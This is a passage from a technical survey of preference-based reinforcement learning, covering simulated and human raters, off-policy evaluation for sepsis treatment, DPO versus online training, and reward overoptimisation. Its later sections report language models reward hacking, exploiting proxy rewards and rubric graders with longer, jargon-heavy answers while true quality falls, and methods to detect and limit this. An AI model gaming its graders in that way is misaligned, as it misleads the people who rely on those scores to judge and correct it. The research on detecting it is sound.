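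The study used the task's own score in place of a human expert, so the rankings contained no errors. The trajectories also came from agents partly trained on different rewards, to provide varied behaviour, whereas a hospital can rank only what its doctors did. Still, the study shows that people find it hard to judge a reward by reading it, even when they have all the information they need.

### Simulated raters and people

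Most tests of preference learning use a simulated rater that never makes a mistake. *B-Pref* (2021) introduced imperfect ones. One makes noisy choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, one gives wrong answers at random, one skips pairs in which neither segment is good, one calls similar segments equal, and a short-sighted one gives more weight to the end of a segment. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the short-sighted rater counts an event ten steps before the end about a third as much as the last step.

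In *B-Pref*, wrong answers did the most damage, and policies often performed poorly with the noisy rater and the one that made random mistakes. Skipping pairs or calling them equal did little harm, and on a four-legged robot it led to better results than perfect answers did. The agents could practise and ask about new behaviour throughout training, so an offline learner might cope less well with the same mistakes. *B-Pref* also tested one flaw at a time, whereas a tired doctor might have several.

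In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels from about 100 paid workers, none of whom had worked on reinforcement learning or robotics. The researchers showed them five labelled examples and discarded labels from workers who did badly on questions that experts had already answered. In a test with only five workers and one task with clear rules, in which a car turns left, these steps raised agreement with expert labels to 98 per cent.

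The next table shows average scores on nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running robots. Scripted labels come from the true reward.

| Offline algorithm | Reward network | True reward | Scripted labels | Workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Ordinary | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL | Transformer | 81.6 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | Ordinary | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | Transformer | 78.3 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
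| TD3BC | Ordinary | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 76.5 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With implicit Q-learning (IQL), the workers' labels did about as well as the scripted ones. This is weaker evidence that the two are equally good than it appears, because several of these datasets can yield good policies even from wrong rewards. On one mixture of medium and expert walking data, every reward source in the IQL tests scored between 109 and 112. On other datasets, details such as the reward model's architecture mattered more than who gave the labels. With the same workers' labels on a varied set of hopper recordings, IQL scored 87 using an ordinary reward network and 23 using a transformer.

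Workers' labels sometimes led to better policies than scripted labels did. In the game Breakout, policies scored 33.5 with workers' labels and 3.0 with scripted ones, against 79.9 with the true reward. In three driving tasks, policies trained on workers' labels succeeded 71 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63 per cent for scripted labels and 70 per cent for a reward the researchers built from eight factors. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scripted labels reflect only the reward within a clip, while people also consider where the behaviour is leading. This fits Knox and colleagues' finding that regret predicts people's choices better than summed reward does. Tests with simulated raters can therefore underestimate the value of people's labels, as well as overestimate it.

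A smaller study gives clearer evidence about the learned reward because it used the larger maze, where training with rewards of zero or a constant fails. Shin and colleagues asked six people to make 100 comparisons each to teach an agent where to go. Policies trained with a reward learned from 15 of one person's comparisons had an average return of 119.8, close to the 134.6 achieved with the true reward, compared with 34.5 when every reward was zero. All six people also taught an agent to circle an open maze.

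The study found no benefit from selecting comparisons by disagreement. Selecting the 15 this way gave an average of 117.3, slightly below random selection. When the researchers selected 15 from all 600 pooled answers, the two methods were nearly equal, at 122.6 and 122.5. The reward models could not retrain quickly enough between questions, so people answered random questions first and the disagreement method chose among those answers. Shin and colleagues think that 100 answers gave it too little to choose from.

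### Tests on robots and in hospitals

Researchers can test the entire offline process on real robots when a failure, such as dropping a toy, does little harm. Liang and colleagues did this when they tested Robometer on two tasks, whereas the robots in the RoboReward and PrefO2O experiments practised with the learned reward before their final tests.

Clinical tests have to check the labels, the reward and the policy separately. In Tan and colleagues' sepsis study, clinicians checked only the labels, and the evidence about the policy came from old records. Clinicians could next review the policy's recommendations for recorded patients. This could reveal dangerous doses, but not whether patients would do better under the policy.

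### Estimating a policy's value from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of a new policy from data that another policy produced. The most direct method gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would. For $n$ recorded trajectories, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}\right)\hat R(\tau_i),$$

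where $\hat R$ is the return under the learned reward. If a doctor chose a treatment half the time and the new policy always chooses it, that step doubles the patient's weight.

The product shrinks the useful data quickly. Suppose the new policy recommends a single treatment at each of 13 steps, and each time there is an independent 80 per cent chance that the doctor gave it. About 1,060 of the 19,275 sepsis patients would have received the recommended care at every step. If the chance were 50 per cent, only two or three patients would have, and the estimate would depend entirely on them. The weights may also be wrong, because doctors' choices depend partly on things missing from the records.

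Another method estimates $Q(s,a)$ for the new policy from the recorded transitions. It avoids the long product, but its estimates can be badly wrong for treatments that doctors rarely gave. Lowering the estimates in such cases, known as pessimism, makes them safer for deciding whether to use a policy but less accurate as forecasts.

A learned reward adds an error that neither method can remove. If $V_{\hat r}$ is the policy's real value under the learned reward and $V_r$ its value under the true one, then

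$$\hat V - V_r = (\hat V - V_{\hat r}) + (V_{\hat r} - V_r).$$

More patient records reduce the first difference, which comes from limited data, but not the second, which comes from the wrong reward. Training tends to increase the second difference because it selects a policy that scores highly under $\hat r$. Suppose the reward model overrates a low dose by 0.5 points per step. A policy that gives this dose at all 13 steps will look 6.5 points better than it is, and an evaluation that uses the same reward model will contain the same error.

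A hospital could set some comparisons aside to train a second reward model for evaluation. If the first model overrated the low dose by chance, the second will probably not repeat the error, but it would repeat an error that comes from a pattern in the records. The hospital could also evaluate the policy on survival, which needs no learned reward. However, this would not show whether the policy reduces lasting organ damage, which the comparisons were supposed to capture.

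### Choosing settings without a simulator

Published results usually depend on settings that the researchers chose by running policies in the test environment. *B-Pref*, for example, tuned every algorithm separately for each environment. Shin and colleagues used AWR because they had found it worked across their tasks. A hospital that adopts one of these methods cannot choose settings this way.

The settings can matter as much as the method. When a robot arm had to pick objects from a bin, OPRIDE scored 93 with the discount factor lowered to 0.7 for uncertain steps, but 72 with 0.5 and 71 with 0.95. Applying the lower factor to 10 or 50 per cent of the steps instead of 30 also cut the score to between 71 and 73. Yang and colleagues recommend applying it to a larger share of steps for harder tasks, but a user without a simulator may not know how hard the task is.

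Some settings can be chosen with recorded data alone. New comparisons can help decide how large to make the reward network or when to stop training it, although in the kitchen results a more accurate model does not always give a better policy. Off-policy evaluation can compare policies trained with different settings, but the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Setting aside some patients' data for a final evaluation would remove this source of error, provided nobody then uses the result to choose another setting.

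## Fixed preference datasets in language model training

The largest practical use of preference learning is in training language models. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the policy is the model. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely.

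Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that the transitions in language model training are known and deterministic, because adding a token to a text always gives the same text with that token at the end. This makes the problem easier in one respect than treating sepsis or controlling a robot. For a single answer, the transition term in Pace and colleagues' bound is zero, so only the reward is uncertain. Developers can also generate as many new answers as their computing budget allows without harming anyone, so the scarce data are human judgements. The advantage shrinks when a model holds long conversations or operates software, because the replies from the user or the software are uncertain.

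### Three ways to use the comparisons

| Arrangement | Answers that train the policy | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with reinforcement learning | New ones from the current policy | A reward model trained on fixed comparisons |
| Direct preference optimisation | The fixed, compared answers | The fixed comparisons themselves |
| Repeated collection | New ones in every round | New comparisons by people or by a model |

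Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual form of the first arrangement. A model first learns to imitate good answers, which gives a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It then writes pairs of answers, people pick the better one in each pair, and a reward model $r$ trains on their choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. Finally, reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

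$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The *KL divergence* is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises departures from the reference.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the objective above:

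$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, but rearranging the formula gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \lambda\log Z(x),$$

and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With $y_w$ as the preferred answer, $y_l$ as the rejected one and $\sigma$ as the logistic function, the loss becomes

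$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with the policy in place of the reward, so the largest updates again come from pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

As in contrastive preference learning, the loss depends only on the compared options. If people prefer answer A to answer B, for example, training can move probability to other answers that nobody compared.

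| | Answer A | Answer B | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Trained policy 1 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Trained policy 2 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, both trained policies imply a two-in-three chance that people prefer A, so they have the same loss. But if the second policy puts all of its 97 per cent on one answer that the reference policy gave 0.1 per cent of the time, its KL divergence is 6.6, compared with 0.07 for the first policy. Reinforcement learning would generate that answer during training and the policy would be penalised for it, but the answer isn't in the data DPO trains on.

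In the third arrangement, often called iterative or online DPO, the current model writes new answers, a judge ranks them, and DPO trains on those rankings. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that this exposes ranking mistakes that fixed comparisons miss, although only among answers the model produces. The new rankings add information about preferences if people make them, but not if they come from a reward model trained on the original comparisons.

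### Fixed answers against new ones

Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as reinforcement learning on models with up to 6 billion parameters, but larger controlled comparisons in 2024 contradicted this. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as a stand-in for people to relabel four public datasets. They trained 770-million-parameter policies with the same loss, either on the datasets' fixed answers or on new answers ranked by a smaller preference model trained on the same labels. Training on new answers gave a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, even though the researchers tuned only the fixed-answer version extensively.

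The result is puzzling because the smaller preference model had no information beyond the fixed comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum. But when they trained models to summarise text, new answers raised the win rate by 10 to 12 points, and this gap stayed about the same as they varied the number of comparisons.

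They explain the gap by arguing that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A model can therefore learn a simple reward from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that score well on simple rewards. They tested this by making the two tasks equally hard. With two-word summaries, the gap shrank to about 1 point. It disappeared when the score was word overlap with a stored reference summary, because computing that score requires the reference, which is already the best answer.

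Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied how recent the answers used in training need to be. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems and, separately, on requests from chatbot users, and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that writes the answers to the latest weights. The last row uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

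| Answer-writing copy updated | Mathematics accuracy (Math500) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Every step (online DPO) | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| Every step (GRPO) | 58.1 | 59.1 |

Occasional updates closed almost the whole gap, although updating every 100 steps was too unstable to use on the chat task. The judgements in all these chat runs came from an existing reward model, so the experiment measures the harm from outdated answers, not from having too few human comparisons.

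A separate reward model accounts for part of the gap even without new answers. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) fitted a reward model to the fixed comparisons and used its predicted probabilities, along with the original choices, as training labels for DPO. A pair of answers to which the reward model gives similar scores is thus treated as close instead of as a clear win. The table gives average win rates for their method, DP3O, against the starting model's answers and the dataset's preferred answers.

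| Method | Clean labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With clean labels, using the reward model's probabilities closed half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, and training took 1.55 hours instead of 2.67. With 45 per cent of labels reversed, iterative DPO collapsed, because it treats a bad reward model's rankings of new answers as certain. Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy directly on comparisons with randomly reversed labels, and trained a reward model built on the same network on the same comparisons. Only the policy could memorise them, which suggests that the reward model is less likely to fit noise.

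New answers can also do worse when the labels are not deliberately noisy. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 on the study's scale, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes the weaker online result to the external reward model, whose biases the online policy kept exploiting. Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model and found the opposite, so the quality of the reward model on the task probably matters more than where it came from.

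### How coverage explains the gap

The policy that moved 97 per cent of its probability to an answer missing from the comparisons is an example of a coverage problem. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can fail unless the reference policy covers every answer that any policy might choose. Reinforcement learning needs the reference policy to cover only the answers of policies within a limited KL divergence from it, because it measures that divergence on answers sampled from the policy being trained and can keep it small.

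This weaker requirement can still be demanding. A policy with a KL divergence of 1 from the reference policy can give an answer a probability of about 9.5 per cent even if the reference policy produces it once in a million times. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a KL limit alone does not guarantee good coverage.

They also tested a hybrid that trains on fixed comparisons with DPO and generates new answers only to measure the KL divergence. It needs no new judgements and outperformed DPO on summaries and chat. Swamy and colleagues point out, though, that such penalties do not fully close the gap.

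Tang and colleagues' experiments show that the variety of answers is not the whole explanation either. They saved every answer from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on this fixed set. This helped little on three of the four datasets, although the set contained everything the online policy had learned from. Mild shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that slightly outdated answers work well. It seems that the answers must resemble what the policy writes at that stage of training.

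New human judgements can bring a larger advantage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses policies based on known features, with true preferences for every new batch of answers. A large enough first batch moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next answers cover the best policy better and comparing them is more informative. If $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy covers the best one, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons when new answers are collected repeatedly, but at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ when all answers come from the starting policy. For an error of 0.1, these are $2.3C$ and $100C$. The theory does not explain Tang and colleagues' results, because their online policies received no new true preferences.

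### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the standard way to measure overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" reward model takes the place of people and labels the comparisons. A proxy reward model learns from those labels, and a policy optimises the proxy while the researchers track the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

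$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and is back at its starting level by about 55.

Methods that avoid an explicit reward model also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

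Tang and colleagues found that the gold win rate rose and then fell whether the policy was trained on fixed or new answers. Their proxy preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the compared answers, which helps explain the fall. New human feedback on the policy's latest answers can slow this decline, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that each round of retraining the reward model brings a smaller gain than the last.

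How much improvement can a given number of comparisons support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified problem in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \ln M\}}.$$

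Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\ln M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The formula also implies that a policy should move further from the reference only as $\ln M$ grows. Moving further than that gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. They chose the answer with the highest proxy score from up to 8,192 candidates and recorded the best gold score. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, $\ln M$ 99.0 per cent and $M$ only 57.1 per cent. The sharply diminishing returns are therefore more certain than the exact formula. These tests used a model's preferences, and people's may give a different curve.

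### Checkable answers and rubrics

Numerical labels have returned to language model training in two forms. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. For other tasks, developers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt, and a second language model marks which criteria the answer meets. If $s_k$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

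$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about allergies and 2 for clear language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking whether an answer is correct is the special case of a rubric with one criterion. Both kinds of score are outcome labels, but unlike a survival label, they are easy to apply to a new answer.

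Lanchantin and colleagues combined verifiable mathematics rewards with a reward model trained on human preferences for chat. The table shows results for online DPO on the same two tests as before.

| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
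| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Chat training alone made the model worse at mathematics. Using both rewards in every batch avoided most of this decline and gave slightly better chat results than chat training alone. Training on the two rewards in sequence produced the highest chat scores, but putting chat last badly hurt performance in mathematics.

The preference-based reward model favoured long answers, so the chat model's answers grew longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which version of the model to keep. In the mathematics training, a correct final answer does not show that the method was sound. They excluded multiple-choice questions because a model can earn the reward by guessing.

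*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

An answer can satisfy a rubric grader without being good, even though explicit criteria make rubrics look harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a cheap grader, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another developer graded the trained model's answers to new medical questions. The score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to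 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

Their remedy removes a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so that no criterion always earns a reward. In the last third of training, removing about half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger grader from 28.2 to 30.1 on medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science. This slowed the decline, but the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. A requirement can also remain in the rubric after one criterion is removed, because similar criteria may repeat it. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria as a group improved the results further.

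A stronger grader cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) found that weak graders often gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, or treated implied points as stated. Stronger graders made fewer of these errors. But when the rubric left out important kinds of failure, graders using it preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

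Developers can check criteria with programs where possible, which leaves less for a grading model to misjudge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this and also gives the grading model only the material it needs for each criterion. To study how to detect reward hacking, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds known biases to a grader and searches the training data for signs that the policy is exploiting them.

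### What carries over to hospitals and robots

Overoptimisation occurs in language models even though the effect of every token is known, so an imperfect reward is enough to cause it. A hospital should therefore expect it in addition to any mistakes about what treatments do. Training a separate reward model and keeping its uncertainty in the labels, as DP3O does, requires no new trajectories. A hospital could try this with doctors' comparisons, but it may not close half of the gap there as it did in language models.

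The derivation of DPO does not apply unchanged to medical treatment, because it assumes that a complete answer is one action whose probability the policy controls. The probability of a recovery also depends on how the patient responds, so the policy's probabilities no longer determine the reward in the same way. For control tasks, contrastive preference learning instead starts from a model of preferences based on regret.

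Language models benefit most from training on new answers, which is the hardest part to reproduce in offline reinforcement learning. A hospital could train on new treatment decisions only in a learned simulator, which has errors of its own. It also can't limit the KL divergence as exactly, because it has to estimate how often its doctors would choose each treatment, whereas a language model can calculate the reference policy's probability for any answer. The hospital's estimates are poor for rare treatments.

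Language model developers can have a stronger judge grade a thousand new answers every 20 training steps to find the point where quality starts to fall. A hospital would have to treat patients with the new policy to make the equivalent check. Robots fall between these two cases, because a robot can often try a new policy safely, but each attempt takes time and wears the machine.
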